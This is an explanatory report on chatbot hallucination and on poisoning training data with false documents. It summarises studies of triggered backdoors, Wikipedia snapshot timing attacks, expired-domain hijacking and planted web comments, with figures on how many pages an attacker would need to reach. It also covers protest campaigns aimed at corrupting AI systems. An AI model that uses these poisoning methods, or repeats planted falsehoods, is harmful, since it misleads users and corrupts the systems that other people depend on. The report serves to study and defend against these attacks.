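# Hallucination and inconsistent answers in chatbots trained on tainted documents

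## Ordinary hallucination and tainted documents

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a program that answers written questions in fluent prose. It is built on a large language model, which *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) defines as a probability distribution over sequences of words. Developers fit that distribution to enormous collections of text, mostly from the web, and some of that text is false. A tainted document adds false or manipulated text to such a collection, whether or not anyone intended it to.

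Chatbots also make false statements that did not come from their training documents. Researchers call this hallucination, and "ordinary" here means that the training text is not the source of the error. Ordinary hallucinations and errors learned from tainted documents can look identical to a user, but they have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

### How a chatbot is made

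Language models process text as tokens, which are short strings of characters, sometimes whole words but often fragments. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which a model may receive as D, EEP, SEE and K. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the tokens so far. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability should fall on "Paris". Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

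Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, which for a commercial system contains trillions of tokens. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to give the tokens that actually came next a higher probability. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 0.5 produces a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 produces one of about 4.6.

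Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but makes a poor assistant. To turn base models into assistants, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) used a common two-step method in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on sample conversations with good replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse. Developers may later update the finished model by continual pretraining, which is more next-token prediction on newly collected text.

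Chatbots choose each token by a process called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how often they choose less likely tokens. The software raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to about 78%, 20% and 2%, and a temperature of 2 flattens them to about 47%, 33% and 19%. At zero the software always takes the most likely token, so in principle the same prompt always gets the same reply. Above zero, two people can ask the same question and get different answers even though the model hasn't changed.

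A chatbot's prompt usually contains more than the user's question. As Sadeddine and colleagues describe, the provider puts standing instructions before the question, and many products also use retrieval, in which the system fetches documents that match the question and adds them to the prompt. A tainted document can therefore affect an answer either through training or through a search made when the user asks the question.

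### Why true text still yields false answers

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. The model could have given these wrong answers even if nobody had ever published them.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, explains that pretraining text isn't labeled true or false, so the model sees only examples of fluent writing. More text reduces spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't follow any. A model can learn from a million biographies that a date comes after "was born on" and still have no basis for choosing the birthday of someone they don't cover.

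Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks, generating a statement and judging whether a statement is valid. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Now set up a test in which half the items are true statements from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The theorem, for error-free training data, is

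err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of test items that it misjudges. The last term, δ, measures calibration by comparing the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold with their total probability in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its penalty by simple rescaling. A calibrated model that cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones will therefore generate invalid ones at roughly twice the rate at which it misjudges test items.

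Suppose one birthday is missing, so the model has no information about the date. If we ignore leap years and the option of declining to answer, one date is valid and 364 are errors. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. It is right on the false half of the test and wrong on the true half, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

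The paper estimates how often a model meets such a question using the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, we should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The facts seen once are used to estimate how much the training data leaves out; the claim is not that models forget whatever they see only once. This statistical method goes back to Alan Turing and relies on the idea that if many items in a sample appear only once, a good deal must still be missing from it.

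The exact theorem subtracts correction terms that shrink as the data grow. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million birthday statements and about 8% for one million. Below roughly 300,000 statements, the formula guarantees nothing. Using the full 20% as the minimum error rate is a rule of thumb for very large collections.

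Rare facts don't explain every hallucination. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK in ten trials out of ten, answering 2 or 3, although counting letters follows a simple rule. The paper attributes this to a poor fit between model and task, since tokens hide the letters, and notes that DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, counts reliably. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds the case of invented references. These are among the best-known hallucinations, even though the web repeats the titles of books and articles many times, so their singleton rate should be low. The paper again attributes the errors to poor representation, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

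The theorem covers pretrained models only. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already derived a lower bound on hallucination under ideal data conditions. The 2025 paper uses a simple counterexample to show that hallucination is not inevitable in chatbots. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does sums on a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of language. Vempala has described the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk, though the 2026 version cites follow-up experiments that largely support the link between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

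Chat training could in principle teach a model to say when it doesn't know an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore scores better on average than abstaining. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed, nine give no credit for abstaining, and WildBench gives partial credit at best.

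OpenAI's figures on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how ranking models by accuracy can hide wrong answers. The model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and skipped 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and skipped 52%. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher, but if each wrong answer loses a point, it scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. Kalai and colleagues want each test's instructions to state such a penalty. If a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. With a 3-point penalty, that threshold is 75%.

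The 2026 paper also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% of questions to about 9%, but correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%, so the safer system would rank lower on accuracy. The safeguard depends on guesses varying between attempts, so a model that has absorbed one particular falsehood can give it twice and pass.

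### When the training text is itself wrong

Kalai and colleagues deliberately assume clean training text, because hallucination is harder to explain under ideal conditions. They cover errors already in the data in a short paragraph on "garbage in, garbage out". They note that large collections often contain numerous factual errors, which base models may reproduce, but they consider this self-evident and don't treat it formally. They add that realistic data should push error rates above the theorem's lower bounds, and that chat training reduces some inherited errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The theory doesn't establish how much a given amount of false text matters, or which answers it affects.

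Earlier work had studied inherited errors directly. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) distinguished two reasons why a model might answer falsely. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3, then a leading model, gave 14812 instead of 152,643 because it had not learned multiplication well enough. When asked who really caused the attacks of 11 September 2001, it answered that the US government had, because it was imitating false claims in its training text. Lin and colleagues called answers of the second kind imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that have a high likelihood on the training distribution.

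As models improve, ordinary hallucination should become less common, while errors learned from tainted documents should become more common. Suppose nine pages in ten give the same false answer to a question. The training penalty is then lowest when the model gives that answer a 90% probability, and a better learner gets closer to that figure. To test this, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would answer wrongly. The best model was truthful on 58% of them and a human participant on 94%. Within a family of models, the largest was generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, and the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck.

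The authors acknowledge a weakness in that result. They used the largest GPT-3 model to filter many of the questions, so the set might exploit weaknesses of large models that have nothing to do with imitation. However, larger models did better on control questions that had the same syntax but did not involve a misconception, which is evidence against that explanation. The scores are out of date because the models predate modern chat training, but the distinction has lasted.

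In the rest of this report, a learned falsehood is a false statement that a model repeats because its training documents presented it as true. Whether it counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. Kalai and colleagues mostly use "hallucination" to mean any plausible falsehood, which includes learned falsehoods. They also mention a common alternative definition, output that is not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Learned falsehoods are not hallucinations under that definition, because they are grounded in the training data, even though the documents are wrong.

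### Who writes tainted documents

Some tainted documents are attacks. In data poisoning, an attacker places documents in a collection so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants, for instance by revealing the private instructions in its prompt. Propaganda written for human readers can unintentionally have the same effect if a crawler collects it. Zhang and colleagues list product promotion among an attacker's possible goals, and they tested whether planted conversations could make a model favour one brand of printer over another.

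Others taint documents out of mischief or grievance. A hoaxer invents a fact to see who will believe it. Zhang and colleagues describe a scenario in which a publisher who objects to the use of its work adds a hidden phrase to its own pages so that a chatbot that retrieves them produces nonsense.

A great deal of false text gets into training data by accident. It includes superstitions, outdated pages, honest mistakes and fiction, whose authors never claimed it was true. In tests by Lin and colleagues, GPT-3 produced the claim that all artificial intelligences currently follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's stories, and the advice to invite a suspected vampire in and stake him. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) point out in *Layer of Truth* that the collections used for continual pretraining inevitably mix verified facts with speculation, error and coordinated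 misinformation.

A sentence saying that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile changes a model's parameters in the same way whether a vandal or a tired student wrote it, because pretraining uses the text without any information about motive. Intent matters indirectly, because someone acting deliberately can repeat a claim hundreds of times, vary its wording, or attach it to a phrase that ordinary writers never use. Outsiders can seldom check which of these happened, since developers, as Sadeddine and colleagues observe, do not usually share full details of their training collections.

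### Four ways of going wrong

The most straightforward result is a consistent false answer. Churina and colleagues trained models on false versions of simple facts and found that heavy repetition shifted answers from correct to false, while the share of unclear answers stayed about the same. Users can't tell from the tone that such an answer is false, and asking again may only produce the same answer.

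A chatbot can give inconsistent answers when its model divides probability between them. Suppose the model gives the true answer a probability of 60% and a planted one 40%, and the software samples at a temperature of 1. Two users who ask the same question will get contradictory answers 48% of the time. Ordinary hallucination also produces inconsistent answers, but in the example of the three birthdays, the replies were scattered over dates that may have had no source. When the training documents conflict, the replies alternate between a few answers that each have support in some of the documents. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely repeated answers vary in meaning, treats both patterns as uncertainty.

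In a triggered breakdown, the model behaves normally until a particular word or phrase, the trigger, appears in the prompt. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues planted training documents that paired a trigger with random characters, and the finished chatbots produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. Without the trigger, their output was as fluent as that of clean models, so a tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to find the fault.

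A summary can be faithful to its source without being true. It is faithful if it contains only what is in the source. A chatbot that accurately summarizes a fabricated report produces a faithful but false summary, and the error comes from the report. But if training has biased the model towards some claim or product, the model may distort its summary of an accurate report. A reader who doesn't open the source can't tell which has happened.

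### Poison rate and poison ratio

Researchers experimenting with tainted text report two different percentages. The poison rate is the share of all training tokens that comes from planted documents. Zhang and colleagues mostly used a rate of 0.1%, or 100 million planted tokens in their training collection of 100 billion. The poison ratio is the share of training texts about a single claim that state it falsely. If 1,000 passages name the capital of France and 500 of them give it as Marseille, the ratio is 50%, however large the rest of the collection is.

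Churina and colleagues report ratios from 10% to 100%. Their training texts consisted solely of restatements of the facts under test, so at a ratio of 50% about half of what the model read in that phase was false. Nobody controls close to half of the text on the open web, and their 50% does not measure the same thing as Zhang and colleagues' 0.1%.

In a realistic collection, the two figures can differ greatly. Suppose the collection has a trillion tokens, divided into documents of 500 tokens each. An attacker who plants two million documents about the capital of France reaches a poison rate of 0.1%, but if 18 million honest documents also name the capital, the ratio is only 10%. If only ten honest documents mention an obscure village, 90 planted ones bring the ratio to 90%, though they make up about one token in 22 million.

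## How tainted documents reach a training set

The 90 planted documents about an obscure village can affect a model only if they get into its training data. The attacker has to put them on web pages, a crawler (a program that downloads pages automatically) has to collect those pages, and the text has to get through several rounds of cleaning. Most web pages don't make it through these steps, so an attacker has to plant far more documents than will end up in the training data.

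Many developers start with text from Common Crawl. The Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) describes it as a small nonprofit with a free archive of web pages going back to 2008. It became one of the most important sources of training text after OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020. Common Crawl says its October 2026 archive alone contains 2.16 billion pages.

Developers clean and filter these pages before training on them, but none of the steps checks whether a statement is true. An extraction program first separates the text from menus and layout code. Rule-based filters then discard documents that are very short, repetitive or full of symbols. A language filter keeps only text in the language the developer wants, such as English, and a quality filter scores the writing. Deduplication removes copies. Some developers also have a language model rewrite the remaining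 text in cleaner prose.

### Expired domains and timed edits

For years, most research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated how an outsider would do it. They found that an outsider could exploit the way publishers distribute image collections or the way Wikipedia produces copies of its articles.

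Publishers often release an image collection only as a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Website owners only lease their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. LAION-400M lists about 400 million images, and $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of them, or about 40,000. COYO-700M, another such list, took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains, which together cost less than $1,000.

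Tainting even a very small share of a training set can change how a model behaves. In a closed test, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the collection, and the resulting model mislabelled a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also bought some of the expired domains and logged more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have tainted. They looked for signs that anyone had already used the method and found none. The one suspicious domain in an older collection belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

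This weakness affects collections that exist only as lists of web addresses. Common Crawl distributes the downloaded pages themselves, so everyone who uses a particular archive gets the same text.

Wikipedia also distributes copies of its articles, called snapshots, and asks developers to use them instead of crawling the live site. Editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but if the copying program reaches the article first, the false text stays in that snapshot permanently. Because the program copies articles in a regular order and at a regular speed, Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would copy a given article, usually to within about half an hour.

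From this they estimated how many malicious edits would end up in a snapshot. An edit fails if it comes after the program has copied the article, or so early that an editor removes it first. For each English article, they multiplied the chance that the edit would come before the copying by the chance that it would not be removed first. They then averaged the results and chose the timing that gave the highest average, which was 6.5%. This is well below the roughly 32% of reversions that take more than an hour, because they counted an edit as late if it came after the earliest moment at which copying might have happened, and they gave editors until the latest such moment to remove it.

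An attacker could not have falsified 6.5% of Wikipedia in practice, because that would require editing every article, and Wikipedia's rate limits and bans would stop the attempt early, as the paper acknowledges. An attacker targeting only a few articles would have better odds, because they could try again after each reversion. The study used only Wikipedia's public edit history and involved no edits to the site.

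Of the 35 other Wikipedias the team examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. A smaller encyclopedia takes less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable, and collections in smaller languages tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

Both findings are now partly out of date. The publishers of six image collections have added digital fingerprints that reveal altered files, and the team warned Wikipedia about the timing problem. Wikipedia also makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a modern open training collection from the Allen Institute for AI, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). About 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 come from Common Crawl.

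### Comments on other people's websites

A comment section lets a stranger add text to a page that someone else owns. Graf and colleagues estimated how often such text would end up in a training set, using a method they call HALFLIFE:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

The first factor is the probability that a page is injectable, meaning that an outsider can add text to it. The second is the probability that the added text remains after crawling and extraction, and the third is the probability that the document then passes the filters. Each factor applies only to the pages left after the previous one.

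The team found signs of a comment system on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with planted questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the copies through the extraction program and filters used for Dolma 3. The table applies their percentages to 100,000 pages.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left from 100,000 |
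|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment system | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% | 704 |
| English filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

Together, the three filters keep 5.5% of the documents that reach them. The overall estimate is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%, though the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Deduplication made no difference because it compared whole documents, and the same comment under two different articles produces two different documents.

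To find how many pages to try, an attacker divides the number of planted documents wanted in the final collection by the probability of inclusion. Graf and colleagues use a target of 250, because earlier experiments found that about 250 planted documents could give a model a backdoor. Dividing 250 by 0.0013 gives roughly 190,000 pages, about one in 11,000 of the pages in the October 2026 archive. Only about 6,500 of those would have a comment box, and Graf and colleagues consider this amount of posting feasible with automated software.

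The filters do little against planted comments because they assess the document as a whole. Pages with their original comments passed all three filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones. Most pages were therefore rejected for reasons unrelated to the comment, which left little for better wording to fix. The researchers had GPT-4.1 revise the planted comments over several rounds, using the filter results as feedback, but this did not significantly improve their chances of passing. A page with a test comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored about 300 times the quality filter's pass mark.

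The estimate is less precise than it looks. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, to avoid harming them, but they confirmed on their own copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, that posted comments appear in the extracted text. Their 3.4% figure includes all pages that display a comment system, even those that would not accept a stranger's comment. In a separate tally of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429, or 23%, had a form that worked without an account. If the same share applied to the main sample, an attacker without an account would need to try more than 800,000 pages.

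The formula also leaves out the chance that a moderator deletes the comment, or that the crawler doesn't return to the page while the comment is up. The filters come from a single open pipeline, and the large companies may use stricter ones.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. An attacker would have to try every page in the archive to reach that figure, so the comparison describes the maximum exposure rather than a likely attack. The estimate for 250 documents is more informative. If the true probability of inclusion were ten times lower, the attacker would need to try about 1.9 million pages, which is a lot of work but still less than 0.1% of one month's archive.

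### What rewriting removes, and why advertisements fail

When a developer has a language model rewrite web text, the effect on text planted by an attacker depends on what kind of text it is. Graf and colleagues inserted four kinds into documents that had passed all the filters, using more than 250 documents for each kind. GPT-4o-mini then paraphrased every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Claims that one company or product was better than another remained in 65.3% of the rewritten documents. Random characters, like those Zhang and colleagues used to make chatbots produce gibberish, remained in only 1.2%, and instructions repeated word for word remained in 1.0%. When harmful answers were attached to a trigger, 70% of documents kept the harmful content but only 6.7% kept the trigger.

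Rewriting is a much better obstacle to backdoors than to ordinary falsehoods, because a paraphrase is supposed to change a sentence's wording but keep its meaning, and a backdoor's trigger depends on its exact characters. Rewriting would lower a planted claim's chance of inclusion from 0.13% to about 0.09%, so an attacker who wanted 250 copies included would have to try about 285,000 pages instead of 190,000. However, 250 copies might not be enough, since that figure comes from experiments with backdoors rather than attempts to overturn a well-documented fact.

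Advertisements also put an outsider's text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because an advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run them.

The team then loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser that ran the scripts. Most ad slots now filled, but usually with a frame from another site, whose contents the extraction program cannot read. About 6% contained readable text, all of it either Google's automatic topic links or stray code. Thousands of people can therefore see a false statement in an advertisement without it reaching a training set.

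### The case that poisoning is impractical

Some researchers doubt that attackers can do much in practice. He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, argue that most poisoning studies assume without justification that the attacker has access to the data. They note that Meta cleans the web text for its Llama models and runs it through safety filters and rule-based and model-based quality filters. Data for later training stages is even harder to reach because developers produce and annotate it under their own supervision.

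They also argue that an attacker who poisons one stage of training usually has no control over the next, and that later training can dilute or overwrite the poison. They cite research in which poison added during supervised fine-tuning lost its effect when developers then trained the model on human preferences.

HALFLIFE answers much of the argument about access, at least for pretraining. An outsider who can write on pages that a crawler will copy doesn't need access to the collection itself, and a realistic series of filters let some of that text through. He and colleagues asked for evidence of this kind and cite the Wikipedia attack by Carlini and colleagues as a good example. Their point about cleaning still partly holds, because nobody outside the companies can measure what private filters remove. The estimate also doesn't apply to chat-training data, which developers don't collect from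 comment sections.

Text that gets into the collection may still not affect the finished chatbot. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor lasted through chat training, but when Graf and colleagues trained small models on planted comments, supervised fine-tuning removed most of the effect in the larger of those models.

He and colleagues describe the difficulties of someone who wants a particular result. Accidental errors don't have to produce a particular result. They only have to look like normal text, and some have had decades to spread.

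### A scanning error that became a scientific term

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that sounds like the name of a laboratory technique. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* (February 2025), a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a paper and reported it in November 2022 on PubPeer, a forum where scientists discuss published research. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, searched for the phrase and found it in several others.

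He suggested that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a two-column article from 1959. The word "vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, and a program that read straight across the gap between the columns would have joined them. He also speculated that an AI model had picked up the phrase and used it in text that was then plagiarised in other papers.

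*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) describes how three researchers at Queensland University of Technology tested the connection with AI. They gave several models passages from the original articles and recorded how each one continued. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-3.5's 17 most likely continuations all contained it. The phrase also appeared in the much more recent GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

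Snoswell and colleagues compared what is publicly known about these models' training data and concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source. The evidence is circumstantial because OpenAI has not published the full contents of its training sets, and because GPT-3 was far larger than GPT-2 and might have learned a rare phrase that the smaller model was trained on but did not retain.

Two Iranian papers used the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in 2017 and 2019, before GPT-3 existed, so AI can't have caused these earliest cases. Snoswell and colleagues think the phrase came from a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique. Two unrelated mistakes seem to have produced the same phrase, and models may then have helped to spread it. By April 2025 it had appeared in 22 papers.

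Such a paper is long, fluent and in English, so it should pass the filters that Graf and colleagues tested. Publishers didn't always object to the phrase. Springer Nature retracted one of the papers, but Elsevier at first defended the wording in another, telling Retraction Watch that it was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", and only later issued a correction. A developer could delete every document that contains the phrase, but this would also delete the articles that explain the mistake.

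### Protesters who write for crawlers

In 2026 some opponents of AI began publishing false text for crawlers to collect. Poison Fountain, which started in January, offers website owners links to what it calls an almost endless supply of poisoned training data. The owners hide the links in their pages, where crawlers may follow them. Futurism, drawing on a report in The Register, wrote that the material consists of code with logic errors and other bugs, and that the project's stated aim is to damage machine intelligence. An unnamed participant said the project's members work for major American AI companies.

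All of this information comes from the project itself. Nobody has published figures on how many sites carry the links, how much of the code gets into a training set, or whether it has made any model worse. HALFLIFE doesn't provide these figures, because Graf and colleagues tested short passages of English, not code. According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, companies clean their data long before training, which makes a commercial model hard to poison.

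The success of r/PoisonAI, a Reddit forum also founded in January, is better documented. Exame's *Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário* (2026), a Brazilian magazine report, reported 34,000 members in mid-August, and AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported 46,000 a few days later. The forum's moderator told Exame that he started it simply because he hated generative AI.

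In June, members posted that President Donald Trump had died of rabies on the 7th. The AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo then showed users the same claim. AdNews described this as a language model absorbing the claim, and quoted an academic who called such attacks "pretty effective".

The claim probably never entered a model's training data. Teddy Ferdinand, a security specialist whose analysis Exame reported, explained that the system retrieved the false pages when users searched and then summarised them. Its sources included Reddit posts and a fake local news site. The story went from forum to search summary within the same month, too quickly for the usual cycle of crawling, cleaning and training. Ferdinand added that ten pages copied from a single post can look like ten independent sources. The incident shows that a few thousand people can mislead a search summary, at least for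 a while, but it does not show that they can change what a model has learned.

The forum's other well-known creation, "Dr. Poi Sonai", was less successful. Members gave him a name that puns on "poison AI" and wrote him a long obituary. When Exame searched for him on Google, the AI summary correctly identified him as a fictional character and an internet meme, although it included invented details about the joke's origin.

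The posts on r/PoisonAI could still end up in training data. Exame reports that Google pays Reddit $60 million a year to train its models on the site's conversations. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the subreddit because the content is clearly satire. A developer's filters may remove the jokes before training, but the filters that Graf and colleagues tested could not recognise satire.

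## How a repeated false claim replaces a correct one

A single planted comment that gets through the filters makes almost no difference to what a model learns about a fact that appears correctly on thousands of pages. But each false sentence adjusts the model slightly, and the adjustments add up if the claim is repeated.

### What training does with one false sentence

Suppose a training document contains the sentence "The capital of France is Marseille". For simplicity, assume that each city name is one token and that the model chooses only among Paris (90% probability), Lyon (8%) and Marseille (2%). The model calculates these probabilities from scores called logits. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so raising one city's logit lowers the probabilities of the others.

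The document continues with "Marseille", which gives a penalty of −log 0.02, or about 3.9. The training algorithm then computes how each logit should change to reduce that penalty. Marseille's logit should go up with a strength of 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, which would be smaller if the word had been more probable. The other logits should go down, each with a strength equal to the word's current probability, which is 0.90 for Paris and 0.08 for Lyon.

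The table shows what happens if the algorithm moves the logits by exactly these amounts each time the model reads the sentence.

| Times read | Paris | Lyon | Marseille | Log-likelihood difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 8% | 2% | +3.8 |
| 1 | 74% | 15% | 11% | +1.9 |
| 2 | 47% | 17% | 35% | +0.3 |
| 3 | 26% | 13% | 61% | −0.8 |

Real training takes far smaller steps, so three readings would not be enough. It also changes the model's parameters instead of adjusting the logits directly. Because the same parameters process every sentence, a change that favours Marseille in one wording can also affect other wordings, such as a question about France's seat of government.

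Let r be the poison ratio and p the model's current probability for Marseille, the false answer. A false passage raises Marseille's logit by 1 − p, and a true one lowers it by p. The average change is therefore r(1 − p) − (1 − r)p = r − p, which is zero when p equals r. If half the passages name Marseille and training continues long enough, the model ends up giving Paris and Marseille equal probability, however strongly it favoured Paris at the start.

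### Measuring the preference

The last column of the table is the log-likelihood difference:

ΔLL = log p(correct answer | prompt) − log p(false answer | prompt)

The difference in log probability is positive when the correct answer is more probable than the false one, and negative when it is less probable. At the start, the difference is log 0.90 − log 0.02, or 3.8, which means Paris is 45 times as probable as Marseille. Each drop of 2.3 in the difference divides that ratio by ten.

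The score of an answer with several tokens is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities, so long answers score lower simply because they are long. In their direct tests for *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) avoid this problem by dividing the sum by the number of tokens.

The measure compares only two answers. Probabilities of 60% and 30% give the same result as 0.06% and 0.03%, although in the second case the chatbot will almost always give some other answer. But the measure can detect damage before any answer changes, which a test that only marks answers right or wrong cannot do. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, a small model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases after training on false capitals. In those cases, its average preference for the truth had fallen from 18.4 to 0.15 per token.

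### Repetition at different poison ratios

*Layer of Truth*, which Churina and colleagues revised in February 2026, tested this kind of competition on four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. The researchers collected 212 simple facts and gave each a believable false alternative, such as tiger instead of cheetah for the fastest animal, or 78 instead of 79 for the atomic number of gold. They produced versions of these claims in the style of encyclopedias, news stories, academic papers, forum posts and social media. In one false forum post, a hockey coach explains how to teach beginners to handle the rubber ball.

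Limited computing power restricted the training runs to 52 of the facts. Each run lasted about 12,000 steps of four passages, or roughly 900 passages per fact. The table gives the share of all replies that contained the false answer and the average difference between the logits of the correct and false answers at the end of training. The team calculated this difference for the first token of each answer in the model with 3 billion parameters (3B).

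| Poison ratio | False answers, all models | Average logit difference, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 90% | above 55% | −4.5 |
| 100% | above 55% | −7.3 |

The largest model gave the highest share of false answers, about 64%. According to the paper's abstract, poison ratios of 50% to 100% flipped over 55% of answers, but the detailed results show this only at 90% and 100%. At 50%, fewer than a third of the answers were false.

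Ambiguous replies, which matched neither answer, mostly stayed between 25% and 35% across the ratios, so the false answers took the place of correct ones. Churina and colleagues conclude that repetition replaces a fact instead of making the model uncertain about it. This is true of the totals, but a model that gives both answers equal probability will still switch between them.

Excluding ambiguous replies, the results are fairly close to the r − p formula. At a ratio of 10%, the 3B model gave 64% correct and 8% false answers, so about 11% of its clear answers were false. At 50%, that share was between 36% and 51%, based on the published ranges. The agreement may be partly accidental, because the totals combine questions on which the false claim had very different effects. Even at a ratio of 100%, the false claim did not replace the correct one on some questions.

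Familiar, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones or those tied to a date. This is surprising, because the familiar facts must have appeared far more often in the original training data. It suggests that being well known does not protect a fact once the new text consists almost entirely of contradictions.

The models were trained only on restatements of the tested claims, so their training data included no other text indicating that the French government sits in Paris or that cheetahs outrun tigers. A web collection would contain many such texts.

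### When the answer changes

Churina and colleagues found that preferences often stayed stable for a long time and then changed quickly. When training used only false passages, preferences visibly shifted after about 1,000 steps. They put this at about 100,000 tokens, but their settings allow up to 1,024 tokens per step, or about a million in total. Passages shorter than the maximum would lower that total.

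In the 3B model, the average final logit difference fell from +0.5 at step 100 to −4.8 at step 1,161 and −7.3 at step 11,610. About two-thirds of the drop came in the first tenth of the run.

The paper suggests that a false association stays latent until it reaches a threshold and then takes over. At least part of the pattern has simpler explanations. The paper counts each question as correct or poisoned by the sign of its log-likelihood difference, so a gradual decline registers only when it crosses zero. In the Marseille example, the probabilities moved with every reading, but the most likely answer changed only once. The training schedule also made the largest adjustments early, after a 200-step warm-up, and then steadily reduced them.

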